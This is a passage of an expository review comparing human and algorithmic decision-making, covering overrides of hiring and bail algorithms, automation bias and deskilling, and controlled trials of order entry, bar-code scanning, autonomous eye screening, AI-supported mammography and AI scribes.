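This audit works best for common faults. If a fault affects one case in 10,000, the audit would take about 100 working days, on average, to find one example. It also works only if the auditor can tell that the decision was wrong. An auditor who reads only the record that the program read will also approve the renewal for the patient whose consultant has stopped the drug.

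## Studies comparing people, formulas and people who can overrule them

The handover rule depends on how often a person and a machine would each get a case wrong. Psychologists began measuring this in the mid-twentieth century, when the "machine" was usually an equation worked out by hand. Economists have since studied what happens when staff see a machine's advice and may overrule it.

### Formulas against experts with the same facts

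In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of using a file of facts to forecast, for example, whether a prisoner on parole will offend again. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl define the clinical method as an expert thinking the facts over informally, sometimes with colleagues at a case conference, and the mechanical method as applying a fixed procedure, such as an equation that adds up points for age and past offences. Meehl found about 20 studies that had tried both, and in nearly all of them the mechanical forecasts were at least as accurate.

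In 2000, *Clinical versus Mechanical Prediction*, by William Grove and colleagues, pooled 136 studies comparing experts' forecasts with mechanical ones. The mechanical forecasts were about 10% more accurate on average. They were clearly better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and the experts were clearly better in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two were about equally accurate. The experts' level of experience made little difference, and they did relatively worse when the file included an interview.

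When a formula and a person predict equally well, the formula is still the better choice for an office that handles thousands of cases, because it costs less to apply. When formulas predict better, the usual explanation is that they weigh the same facts the same way every time. A psychologist who weighs them differently from one day to the next adds random error to every forecast.

The comparison has limits for routine transactions. The people and the formula are given the same facts, which excludes anything extra that staff might know, such as a receptionist's knowledge that a patient has been bereaved. A formula's accuracy also depends on applying it to people like those whose data were used to set its weights. And the experts in these studies were predicting human behaviour, which is much harder than checking whether a dose matches the last authorised one.

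### The broken leg

Meehl himself described when an expert should overrule a formula. Suppose an equation gives a 90% probability that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but somebody then learns that he has just broken his leg. Broken legs are too rare to appear in the data behind the equation, so it has no term for them, and any sensible person would abandon its forecast. The hospital letter that stops a patient's drug plays the same role as the broken leg.

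Experts too often think they have found a "broken leg", a fact that justifies overruling the formula. A plaster cast is unmistakable, but most facts that seem to make a case special are weaker evidence, and almost any file contains something unusual if one looks for it. Because real broken legs are rare, even a modest rate of false ones does a lot of harm.

Suppose a formula answers a yes-or-no question in 1,000 cases. Ten of them involve a "broken leg", a decisive fact the formula doesn't take into account, and it gets those wrong. It is right in 80% of the other 990, for a total of 792 correct answers. An expert who can reverse its answers spots 9 of the 10 broken legs but also sees one in 10% of the ordinary cases, where there is none. Reversing those 99 answers makes about 79 right answers wrong and corrects about 20 wrong ones, a net loss of about 59. Even with the 9 cases gained, the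 total falls to about 742. To break even, the expert could raise false alarms in at most about 1.5% of ordinary cases.

This arithmetic counts all errors equally, as most of the studies did. If a missed broken leg does ten times as much harm as an ordinary error, the expert's 9 catches prevent as much harm as avoiding 90 ordinary errors, and the same overrides become worthwhile. The finding that formulas are more accurate than experts is therefore not enough to decide whether an office should let its staff overrule one.

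### Overruling a hiring test

In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied 15 firms that recruited for simple service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. Applicants answered an online questionnaire, and an algorithm graded them green, yellow or red according to how well such answers had predicted success in the job. Recruiters saw the grades but could hire whomever they preferred.

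The firms mainly wanted people who would stay. Half of the recruits who left did so within 99 days, the first weeks of which they spent in paid training. Different locations adopted the test at different times, so the economists could compare recruits hired with and without it. Recruits hired with the test stayed just over 25% longer, so the grades contained information that the recruiters had lacked or not used.

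Recruiters often went against the grades all the same. Hoffman and colleagues count an override each time a recruiter hires a yellow applicant while a green one in the same pool goes unhired, or a red applicant while a yellow or green one does. The override rate is

[h_Y × u_G + h_R × (u_G + u_Y)] / M,

where h is the number hired from each colour, u is the number left unhired, and M is the largest number of overrides possible in that pool. For example, a recruiter with 10 green and 5 yellow applicants who hires 3 greens and 1 yellow has passed over 7 greens for that yellow, which makes 7 overrides. Hiring 4 yellows would have made 40, so the rate is 17.5%. The average across nearly 3,700 pools was 22%.

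Recruiters who overruled the test more often ended up with worse staff, which suggests that they weren't doing so only when they had useful information the test lacked. A recruiter whose override rate was one standard deviation above the average hired people who stayed for about 6% less time, after adjusting for location, date and the mix of applicants. Locations with many overrides also gained less from the test. The improvement was about 26% at a location with an average override rate and about 9% at a location with a rate one standard deviation higher.

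The economists tried to rule out innocent explanations. Their data did not include job offers, so a yellow recruit might have been hired only because every green applicant had turned the job down. But the result held when they kept only the pools with at least as many green applicants as hires. Recruiters might also have accepted shorter stays in return for faster workers, but the economists found no sign of this in output per hour, which was available for about a quarter of recruits.

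The most direct test used applicants whom a recruiter had passed over but who were hired from the same pool in a later month. Green and yellow applicants first passed over for a red stayed in the job about 14% and 12% longer than the red, respectively. Greens passed over for a yellow stayed about 4% longer, but that estimate was too imprecise to mean much. This comparison comes close to showing what would have happened if the recruiter had chosen differently, although it leaves out passed-over applicants who were never hired.

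These recruiters did not supervise the people they chose, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes. The jobs were also simple and solitary. Hoffman and colleagues cite research in more skilled settings where human judgement was useful. In one study, reviewers of scientific proposals provided information that CVs and other measures did not contain.

### Bail, and the outcomes nobody sees

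A firm never finds out how long a rejected applicant would have stayed. *The Selective Labels Problem* describes this difficulty in American bail hearings, where a judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Only defendants whom the judge releases can fail to return to court, so the cases with known outcomes are not a random sample. If a judge jails defendants who arrive drunk, the court's data will show that defendants with a certain record behave well on release, but only because the sober ones were released. An algorithm trained on that data would underestimate the risk of releasing the others. Similarly, when a pharmacist refuses to renew a prescription, nobody learns whether the tablets would have done harm.

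In an influential 2018 analysis of bail in New York, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues used the differences between judges to get around the lack of outcomes for jailed defendants. They started with defendants whom lenient judges had released, so the outcomes were known, and had an algorithm choose which of them to jail until the release rate matched that of a stricter judge. In their simulations, the algorithm could reduce crime by up to about a quarter without jailing more people.

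That analysis compared the algorithm with judges who worked without it. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied a large mid-Atlantic city where judges saw an algorithm's recommendation and could overrule it. They compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. At that rate, a judge who overrules the algorithm only because she wants to release more people will have the same rate of misconduct among the people she releases as the algorithm would, and a judge who is better at spotting risk will have a lower one.

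To do this, the researchers needed to know how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. Cases were assigned to judges more or less at random, so each judge saw a similar mix of people. Suppose that, among defendants with low risk scores, a judge who releases 70% sees misconduct in 10% of those released, and a judge who releases 90% sees it in 12%. Extending the straight line through these two points gives an estimate of 13% for a judge who releases everyone. The researchers repeated this for different cutoffs on the risk score and got similar results with several ways of drawing the line.

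| Study | What nobody sees | How the study fills the gap | What it has to assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffman and colleagues | How long rejected applicants would have stayed | Compares recruiters with similar pools, and people passed over but hired later | Recruiters with many overrides did not face weaker applicants |
| Kleinberg and colleagues | How jailed defendants would have behaved | Lets the algorithm jail only people whom lenient judges released | Lenient and strict judges see similar defendants |
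| Angelova and colleagues | How jailed defendants would have behaved | Extends the trend across judges to a release rate of 100% | The trend continues beyond the most lenient judge |

About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it. On average, their overrides raised the rate of misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better to overrule it at random. But the remaining 10% beat the algorithm, and their decisions were also fairer.

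Angelova and colleagues then built a second model that predicted each judge's decisions from the facts on record. The best judges did better than the models of their own decisions, so they were getting something useful from facts outside the record. The weaker judges did worse than their models, which suggests that what they added was mostly noise. Meehl's followers blamed this kind of inconsistency for experts' errors, and Angelova and colleagues measured it in people who had an algorithm to consult.

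The weaker judges seem to have overruled the formula because they saw exceptions where there were none. They gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little. They jailed more low-risk people after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. In a survey, they attached more importance than the better judges did to demographic factors such as race, and less to mental health, drug use and money.

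The two groups had similar politics and years of experience, but the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. An office therefore can't assume that it should trust its senior staff with overrides, and has to check how each person's overrides turned out. That takes time, because even if 60 of a reviewer's first 100 overrides prove correct, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 70%.

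Evidence from medicine is mixed too. Angelova and colleagues cite one study in which most departures from guidelines for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, had no measurable justification. In another study they cite, doctors and their close relatives followed guidelines on medicines less often than other patients, perhaps because they knew more.

Advice also changes what people decide when they have no view about its accuracy. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive a recommendation. In borderline cases, a recommendation of leniency made lenient decisions 30% to 40% more common. The results fit the idea that following a recommendation gives judges some protection from blame, whereas a judge who releases someone against advice may have to answer for it alone. The same incentive applies to any employee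 who signs off a machine's decisions, including the doctors at insurers whose review of denials could be cursory.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Recruiters and judges intervened too often, but when a machine does nearly all the work, people become more likely to intervene too rarely. In the classic account of why, *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) considered a process-plant operator whose job is to watch an automatic system and to take over, or call someone more experienced, when it goes wrong.

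She argues that designers automate because they think operators are unreliable, but that designers' own errors become a major source of trouble. Designers also leave the operator with whatever they could not work out how to automate. She calls this "an arbitrary collection of tasks", for which the designer may have provided little support, in a passage quoted in Inner Airmanship's blog post on flying, *Isn't it ironic, don't you think* (2018).

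The operator also loses the practice that those tasks require. Bainbridge cites studies in which experienced operators changed a process from one level to another in a few smooth actions, while inexperienced ones repeatedly overshot and corrected. These skills fade without use. Diagnosing a fault also takes knowledge, which people mostly gain by running the process themselves. So an operator who has watched a reliable system for five years may be least able to take over when it fails. A clerk who now sees only the claims that software rejects is in a similar position, except that office software seldom sounds an alarm.

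Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, provide some of the first clinical evidence on whether using AI weakens doctors' own skills. In a colonoscopy, doctors use a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. The study covered four Polish centres that introduced such a system. In examinations done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% before the system was introduced and 22.4% afterwards.

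The doctors were experienced, so inexperience is unlikely to explain the drop. But the study had no comparison group of centres without AI, and the patients or the workload may have changed over the same months. It also covered only a visual skill. A pharmacist's memory for dangerous drug combinations might plausibly fade in the same way, but the study did not test this.

### Whether people notice a wrong suggestion

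Even a reviewer who practises regularly has to decide how far to trust the machine on each case. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) gave professional radiologists different amounts of information about the same kinds of X-ray. Adding the patient's context, which the AI did not have, improved the radiologists' performance, but adding the AI's prediction did not improve it on average. Agarwal and colleagues reported the same two results in a revision dated August 2026.

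The radiologists made two mistakes when they combined the AI's prediction with their own reading. They gave the prediction too little weight, and they treated it as independent of their reading, although both came from the same image. Suppose a radiologist puts the probability of pneumonia at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. If the AI's output were independent evidence that multiplied the odds by 6, the new odds would be 6 to 4, or 60%. But if the AI is reacting to a faint shadow that the radiologist has already considered, its output might only double the odds to 2 to 4, or 33%.

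A radiologist who distrusts the AI and always multiplies the odds by 2.4 will arrive at a probability of about 38%. That is nearly right when both have noticed the same shadow, but far too low when the AI has found something the radiologist missed. No fixed level of trust works for both cases, so the radiologist has to know which case applies, and a probability alone doesn't show that.

People who trust a machine too little on average can still follow it when it is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, some of which were deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience graded about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced graded about 20% correctly and the most experienced about 45%. The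 remaining grades either matched the wrong suggestion or were wrong in some other way.

Language models explain their advice in fluent prose, which might make errors easier to spot or more persuasive. In a randomised trial that Qazi and colleagues released in 2025, doctors in Pakistan worked through written cases with advice from a language model. They had been trained to use AI, including how to evaluate its advice critically, and were free to ignore it. One group received sound advice in every case, and the other received advice with deliberate errors in half the cases. The second group scored roughly 14 percentage points lower on diagnostic reasoning.

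Dratsch's and Qazi's teams planted the errors, and doctors in an experiment know that no patient will suffer. Either fact could make the doctors more or less careful than they would be at work. The two experiments still establish that a qualified person's agreement with a machine is weak evidence that the machine was right.

### Drafted replies to patients

Patients of many American practices can write to their doctor through an online portal, and the software can draft a reply for the doctor to edit and send. This is close to the arrangement offices most often propose for routine work, in which the software prepares the transaction and a person approves it.

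Biro and colleagues (2025), in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, tested whether doctors catch mistakes when they review AI-drafted replies. They had 20 primary-care doctors answer 18 simulated patient messages using AI drafts, four of which contained errors that could have harmed a patient. Only one doctor addressed the errors in all four. For each faulty draft, most doctors missed the problem, and 35% to 45% of the doctors sent the draft unedited.

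The percentages are rough because the test included only 20 doctors. The test also can't show whether drafts make patients worse off overall, because that depends on how often a language model makes such errors in practice and how often hurried doctors make them without drafts. If 1% of real drafts contained a dangerous error and doctors missed two-thirds of them, about 67 of every 10,000 drafts would reach patients with a dangerous error. A practice could tell whether that was an improvement only if it knew how often its doctors make dangerous errors when they write unaided.

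Early evidence that drafts save time, the usual argument for using them, was weak. At the University of California San Diego, Tai-Seale and colleagues (2024) found that doctors with access to drafts spent about 22% longer reading messages and wrote replies that were about 18% longer, but the time they spent replying did not change significantly. At Stanford, Garcia and colleagues (2024) found that clinicians used about 20% of the drafts and saved no measurable time, although they reported feeling less burdened. Both studies used language models that are now several generations old, and doctors should be able to use a larger share of drafts as their quality improves.

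The time a draft saves is roughly

u × w − r,

where u is the share of drafts the doctor can use, w is the time it takes to write a reply and r is the time it takes to read and check a draft. If a reply takes two minutes to write and a fifth of the drafts are usable, the saving disappears once checking takes 24 seconds. At a usable share of 80%, it would take 96 seconds of checking to cancel the saving. But as drafts improve, doctors will find fewer errors per hour of checking and will have more reason to skim. Some of the time an office saves may then come out of the checking that was supposed to make the drafts safe.

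### Designs that help

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid the two mistakes in combining their judgement with the AI's, it is best to give each case either to the AI or to a radiologist, and only rarely to a radiologist with AI assistance. This agrees with the handover rule and adds a point the rule leaves open, that the person who receives a case may do better without seeing the machine's answer.

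Prescription renewals could be divided so that software completes the plain cases alone and a pharmacist decides the others from the record and a conversation with the patient. Nobody would spend the day approving one correct answer after another, a task people do badly. But no one would look at the cases the software completes, so separate audits would have to find its errors.

In another design, the person commits to an answer before seeing the machine's. Fogliato and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested this with veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who had recorded a provisional answer were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion.

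Having a person decide the whole case before seeing the software's answer also takes as long as having no software. The extra time may be justified for a claim where a wrongful refusal would leave someone without treatment, but it would wipe out the savings on an ordinary renewal. An office can reduce the work by having people answer first on only a random sample of cases. It can then estimate how often its reviewers and its software disagree when neither has influenced the other, and follow up the disagreements to find out which was right.

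## Controlled trials of automated clinical tasks

Reviewers who miss planted errors in an experiment may still do better on a working ward with software than without it. To find out, researchers have to compare error counts in real care with those from a period or group without the automation. Hospitals have done this for drug orders since the 1990s, starting with systems that follow written rules.

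### Computerised order entry

A doctor who writes a drug order by hand can leave out the dose, write illegibly or forget that the patient is allergic to the drug. With computerised order entry, the doctor types the order into a system that prompts for missing details and checks the completed order.

Bates, Leape, Cullen and colleagues (1998), in *Effect of computerized physician order entry and a team intervention*, tested a computerized order entry system in two intensive care units and four general units at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. The system checked each dose against an allowed range, and each drug against the patient's allergies, other drugs and laboratory results. It also showed relevant test results while the doctor was ordering and suggested any follow-up orders the first one called for.

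The researchers counted serious errors that reached the patient, meaning those that caused injury or could have done. The rate fell by 55%, from 10.7 to 4.86 per 1,000 patient-days (a patient-day is one patient in hospital for one day). However, injurious and potentially injurious errors fell by very different amounts.

| Serious errors per 1,000 patient-days | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
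| Injured a patient | 4.69 | 3.88 | −17% |
| Could have injured a patient | 5.99 | 0.98 | −84% |
| Total | 10.7 | 4.86 | −55% |

About 86% of the improvement was a reduction in errors that hurt nobody. The fall in injuries was small enough to be due to chance (p = 0.37). Perhaps the injuries depended more on facts about the patient that the rules didn't cover, but there were too few injuries to tell.

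The design was also weaker than it looks, because the 55% figure comes from comparing the same units before and after order entry, with no units that stayed on paper over the same months. Bates and colleagues did randomise some units, but only to compare order entry alone with order entry plus a team intervention that changed the pharmacists' role. The team intervention had no additional effect.

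Researchers in *Effects of Two Commercial Electronic Prescribing Systems on Prescribing Error Rates* had such a group. They counted serious prescribing errors on wards that adopted electronic prescribing and on control wards that did not. They separated procedural errors, such as incomplete or unclear orders, from clinical ones, such as the wrong drug or dose. Dividing their counts by the number of admissions gives these rates:

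| Serious errors per 1,000 admissions | New system, before | New system, after | Control, before | Control, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procedural | 77 | 5 | 29 | 41 |
| Clinical | 173 | 134 | 269 | 212 |
| Total | 250 | 138 | 298 | 253 |

The total number of serious errors fell by about 44% on the wards with the new system and by about 15% on the control wards, although the fall on the control wards was not statistically significant. If the wards with the new system would otherwise have followed the same trend as the control wards, the system reduced serious errors by about a third.

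Procedural errors almost disappeared on the wards that used the system. Clinical errors fell by 23% on those wards but also by 21% on the control wards, so there is little sign that the software helped doctors choose the right treatment. The comparison is imperfect because the control wards started with many more clinical errors and came from only one of the hospitals.

Pooled results are more encouraging about injuries. *The effectiveness of computerized order entry at reducing preventable adverse drug events*, a meta-analysis that searched the literature up to 2013, combined 16 studies of medication errors, six of which also counted preventable injuries from drugs. Order entry was associated with 54% fewer errors and 53% fewer preventable injuries than paper, though the range for injuries was wide, from 29% to 69% fewer. Thirteen of the 16 studies compared the same hospital before and after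 it introduced order entry, so a general improvement in care could explain part of both figures.

More checks may also help. An abstract on the website Neonatology on the Web reports error rates on three medical units, measured in four different years while the hospital kept adding features to its order-entry system. Excluding missed doses, the rate fell by 81%, from 142 to 26.6 per 1,000 patient-days. It is harder to credit the software with the whole fall because much else can change on a ward over such a long period.

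### Bar codes at the bedside

A nurse can miscopy a correct order onto a medication chart or pick up the wrong packet. In a bar-code system, the order goes electronically to the nurse's list. At the bedside, the nurse scans the patient's wristband and the drug, and the system warns if they don't match the order.

Poon and colleagues (2010), in *Effect of bar-code technology on the safety of medication administration*, studied an academic medical centre as it introduced the technology. Observers watched staff give 14,041 doses on units with and without bar codes. Errors other than giving a dose early or late occurred in 11.5% of doses without bar codes and 6.8% with them, a reduction of 41%. Two clinicians judged which errors could have harmed the patient, and these fell from 3.1% to 1.6% of doses.

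Errors fell by about 47 per 1,000 doses, including 15 that might have caused harm. About 68 errors per 1,000 doses remained, 16 of them potentially harmful. Early and late doses also became less common, but potentially harmful ones did not fall significantly. The researchers did not count actual injuries, and the units were not randomly assigned to the two groups.

The system eliminated errors in copying orders, which had affected 6.1% of transcriptions. It did this by removing the copying step, which is more dependable than adding a warning that people can ignore.

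Barcode scanning protects only the doses that staff scan. In *Effect of automated unit dose dispensing with barcode scanning*, a hospital combined scanning with machines that packed single doses, and errors fell from 19.5% to 15.8% of doses. Potentially harmful errors fell from 3.0% to 0.3%, and all the remaining ones involved unscanned doses. Nurses may have skipped scanning when a drug was awkward to give, which could explain some of the difference between scanned and unscanned doses. The study also had no comparison group.

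Not every scanner has produced a clear benefit. *The impact of a novel medication scanner on administration errors* describes a feasibility study of tablets and capsules on a 30-bed respiratory ward. Errors other than timing errors fell, but the reduction was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for other differences. The ward was too small to show whether the scanner failed or had a modest effect that the study missed.

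Each part of order entry and bar-coding blocks a particular error. In Reason's terms, most of these are slips and lapses.

| Mechanism | Error it blocks | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Required fields | A missing dose or an unreadable drug name | A complete order for the wrong drug |
| Dose-range check | 50 mg typed for 5 mg, if 50 is outside the range | A wrong dose inside the range |
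| Allergy and interaction checks | Forgetting an allergy or another drug on the record | An allergy or drug that nobody recorded |
| Suggested follow-up orders | Forgetting a blood test that the drug requires | A patient who needs an unusual test |
| Electronic transfer | Copying the order wrongly | An error in the original order |
| Wristband and drug scan | Giving a drug to the wrong patient | Poor technique, or a dose nobody scans |

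A mistaken plan can pass all these checks. This is consistent with the results on the wards with electronic prescribing, where incomplete orders almost disappeared but clinical errors fell no faster than elsewhere. Both technologies also introduce new errors, which workplace studies have recorded in detail.

### Refill protocols

A refill protocol applies the same approach to repeat prescriptions. Staff or software check each request against stated conditions, approve it if it meets them all, and pass it to a clinician if it doesn't. The more requests meet the conditions, the less work is left for the clinician.

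The share of refill requests that meet a protocol is hard to interpret without knowing the protocol's rules. If 700 of 1,000 requests meet it, a practice could raise the number to 800 by no longer requiring a recent blood test. That would make the protocol look more productive but might make it less safe, so a study of refill protocols also needs to compare patient outcomes.

In *Implementation of an Integrated, Clinical Decision Support Tool*, a controlled before-and-after study from 2025, a request to refill a blood-pressure drug triggered a check of the patient's chart. Clinicians then decided whether to approve the medications prepared under the protocol. The main outcome was blood-pressure control among all eligible patients with diagnosed hypertension at each practice, including those who had not asked for a refill. Including them avoids counting only the patients the tool reached,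 but makes a benefit to those patients harder to detect.

The researchers also measured how often clinicians approved what the protocol had prepared. A high approval rate could mean that the rules are good or that busy clinicians approve whatever they are shown. It also doesn't show what share of all requests could go through without a clinician.

This arrangement could also resolve the disagreement between Chen and Escobedo over whether refills should bring patients back for review. A refill request still prompts a review, but software starts it and the clinician acts on the result. This arrangement reduces the clinician's work less than a protocol that completes the renewal.

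### Eye screening without a doctor

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels at the back of the eye, a condition called diabetic retinopathy that can lead to blindness. Regular photographs of the retina can reveal it, but somebody has to read them. IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, reads them without a doctor. Clinic staff take the photographs, and the software decides whether the patient should see a specialist. In April 2018 it became the first autonomous AI diagnostic system authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

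The FDA based its decision on the *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, which enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at primary-care clinics. Specialists at a reading centre graded more detailed images of the same patients to determine who had more than mild disease. The software detected 87.2% of patients with more than mild disease (its sensitivity) and cleared 90.7% of those without it (its specificity). It produced a result for 96.1% of patients.

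About 24% of participants had more than mild disease. At that rate, among 1,000 patients with usable photographs, the software would correctly refer about 208 and needlessly refer about 71. It would clear the remaining 721 or so, including about 30 who had more than mild disease and would have little reason to question the result.

The trial compared the software with an expert standard, but in practice the alternative is often a referral to an eye doctor whom the patient never sees. An examination that detects every case but reaches only 80% of patients finds fewer cases than one that detects 87% and reaches everyone. A later randomised trial, ACCESS, tested whether autonomous screening reaches more people. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints*, which reviews such systems, reports that autonomous screening raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed screening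 to 100%. So the software may help most by giving a result at a visit the patient was already making.

The software's measured accuracy in ordinary clinics depends partly on how researchers count the patients it cannot assess. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* (2026) compared the software with examinations by an ophthalmologist. For severe retinopathy, sensitivity was 94.4% and specificity 90.5% among patients whose photographs the software could analyse. Every accuracy figure fell when the researchers included patients with no photograph or one that the software could not analyse.

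Sending those patients to an eye doctor is an intended handover, so their cases are not wrongful approvals. But they still take up a specialist's time, and a clinic that expects them to make up about 4% of its patients, as in the pivotal trial, could run short of appointments if the share is higher. Clinics in Thailand also had trouble with this.

The standard for a correct answer matters as much. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* describes a Dutch test in which the same software found 91% of patients who needed referral under one set of grading criteria but only 68% under another, because the two sets defined the disease differently. An office that automates claims for "medically necessary" treatment should expect the same difficulty if two reviewers would interpret that phrase differently.

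The same review covers a Spanish before-and-after study of more than 42,000 patients. General practitioners there already read the photographs, and they became better at finding disease after a program called NaIA-RD was introduced. When used autonomously, the program reduced clinicians' workload more than fourfold and missed no case of sight-threatening disease. The workload result is more relevant than the pivotal trial to what an office might save, but a before-and-after study can't establish how much of the doctors' improvement was due to the program.

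By 2026, IDx-DR's manufacturer was reporting that more than 1,000 clinics used the software, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*. The company accepts contractual liability for the software's readings, which the article calls exceptional. This liability gives the manufacturer a reason to find errors. That incentive matters because, as *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* points out, when clinicians no longer do the readings, a continual source of feedback is lost.

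### Mammography with one reader or two

In Sweden, as in much of Europe, two radiologists normally read each mammogram, although they detect cancer in only about five of every 1,000 women screened. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial used AI to decide which mammograms needed the second radiologist.

Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, describe a procedure in which AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, set so that about a tenth of mammograms received each score. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. For scores of 8 and above, the AI also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists first read the image without the marks. They were to call back for more tests any woman in the top 1% of risk, unless the finding was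 an obvious false alarm.

At least one radiologist therefore read every mammogram, so coverage, as defined for office transactions, was zero. The AI shifted radiologists' attention from low-risk to high-risk images. Reading a tenth of the women's mammograms twice and the rest once gives an average of 1.1 readings per woman, 45% fewer than reading them all twice, which is close to the 44.2% reduction in the trial.

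Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women at four sites to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. The software failed on 342 examinations in the AI group, about 0.6%, and those received standard reading. These were the easiest kind of case to hand over to human readers, because the software had clearly produced no answer.

An interim safety check on the first 80,000 women found 244 cancers with AI and 203 without, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The difference was clearer by the end of the trial, when Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, reported 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, or 6.4 and 5.0 per 1,000 women. The share of healthy women recalled for more tests was almost the same in both groups.

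Finding more cancers does not always help patients, because some grow so slowly that they would never have caused trouble, and detecting them leads to needless treatment. Most of the extra cancers were small invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes. Detection of the lowest-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts, which are the most likely to be harmless, did not increase.

Researchers needed another two years to see what the screening had missed. Interval cancers are found between screenings and tend to be more aggressive. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the counts as 82 and 93 women.

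The ratio of the two interval-cancer rates was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial narrowly met its aim of ruling out an increase of 20% or more, but the result is compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The 12% reduction cited in news reports did occur in the trial, but it may have been due to chance.

Sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, and this difference was statistically significant. It comes from dividing the cancers found at screening by the total found at screening or in the interval:

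AI: 338 / (338 + 82) = 80.5%

Standard: 262 / (262 + 93) = 73.8%

The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers, so its total was higher by 65. Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers at the start. Chance may account for some of the difference. The rest are cancers that would otherwise have been found at a later screening or never found. Screening is meant to find cancers earlier, while finding cancers that would never have appeared is overdiagnosis, but both raise sensitivity in this calculation. Interval cancers are therefore the better guide to whether women were safer, and by that measure AI-supported screening was at least about as safe as double reading.

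The AI group had fewer interval cancers that were invasive (75 against 89), large (38 against 48) or of the more aggressive types (43 against 59). The researchers present these comparisons as descriptive and do not claim that any of the differences is more than chance.

The trial tested the procedure as a whole, so it can't show how much of the effect came from the risk score, the marks on the image or the instruction to recall the top 1%. Radiologists knew which group each mammogram was in and could see the score, which might have led them to look harder when it was high and less carefully when it was low. The trial measured workload in readings rather than minutes. If a reading with AI took 20% longer, a 44% cut in readings would save only about 33% of the time.

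Only radiologists with more than two years' experience in breast imaging could read mammograms alone. An outside radiologist quoted by Science Media Centre Spain in *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) points out that the trial covered one country, one AI system and one type of mammography machine. He adds that the researchers did not record race or ethnicity and did not assess long-term outcomes or cost-effectiveness.

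MASAI used version 1.7 of an AI system called Transpara, which has since been updated. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* (2026) compared versions 1.7 and 2.1 on past mammograms from Norway. Version 2.1 gave the highest risk score to more of the cancers found at screening (93.5%, up from 87.1%), but not to more of the interval cancers (44.5%, compared with 45.0%), which are the most dangerous to miss. With either version, MASAI's rule would have assigned a single reader to more than half of the women who later developed an interval cancer.

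Many Swedish regions have started using AI in mammography, according to Lund University, although some questions about it remain open. If they have a radiologist read every image, as the MASAI trial did, they have better evidence than most buyers of automation. Letting AI clear low-risk mammograms without a radiologist would save more work, but MASAI did not test that.

### AI that writes the notes

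AI scribes automate a task much closer to office work. They listen to a consultation, transcribe it and draft a note for the doctor to correct and sign. Doctors already use human scribes for this. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* (2026), a review of such tools, describes a study at two emergency departments where human scribes reduced the time spent on notes by 36%. An AI scribe can therefore be faster than a doctor typing alone but no better than a human scribe, though it may cost less.

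The fullest comparison of results is in *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a review published in August 2026. It covers 13 studies of AI scribes, only two of which were randomised. In one of these, Lukac and colleagues assigned 238 outpatient doctors in 14 specialties to a commercial scribe (DAX Copilot or Nabla) or to their usual way of working. Scores on a task-load questionnaire fell by 39.9 points with DAX Copilot and 31.7 with Nabla. Both reductions were statistically significant, and the doctors also reported less exhaustion from work.

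Doctors knew whether they had a scribe, so their hopes for the new tool could have influenced their answers. This matters more if a clinic plans to use the result to book extra patients than if it wants doctors to feel less burdened, since doctors are the best judges of how burdened they feel.

Evidence that scribes save time is weaker. Across the studies the review pooled, the average reduction in documentation time was 0.24 standard deviations, a measure of how much times varied among doctors. The confidence interval ran from a reduction of 1.10 to an increase of 0.61, so the pooled result doesn't establish that scribes save any time. The reviewers rate the certainty of this evidence as low and note that a few commercial products dominate the research.

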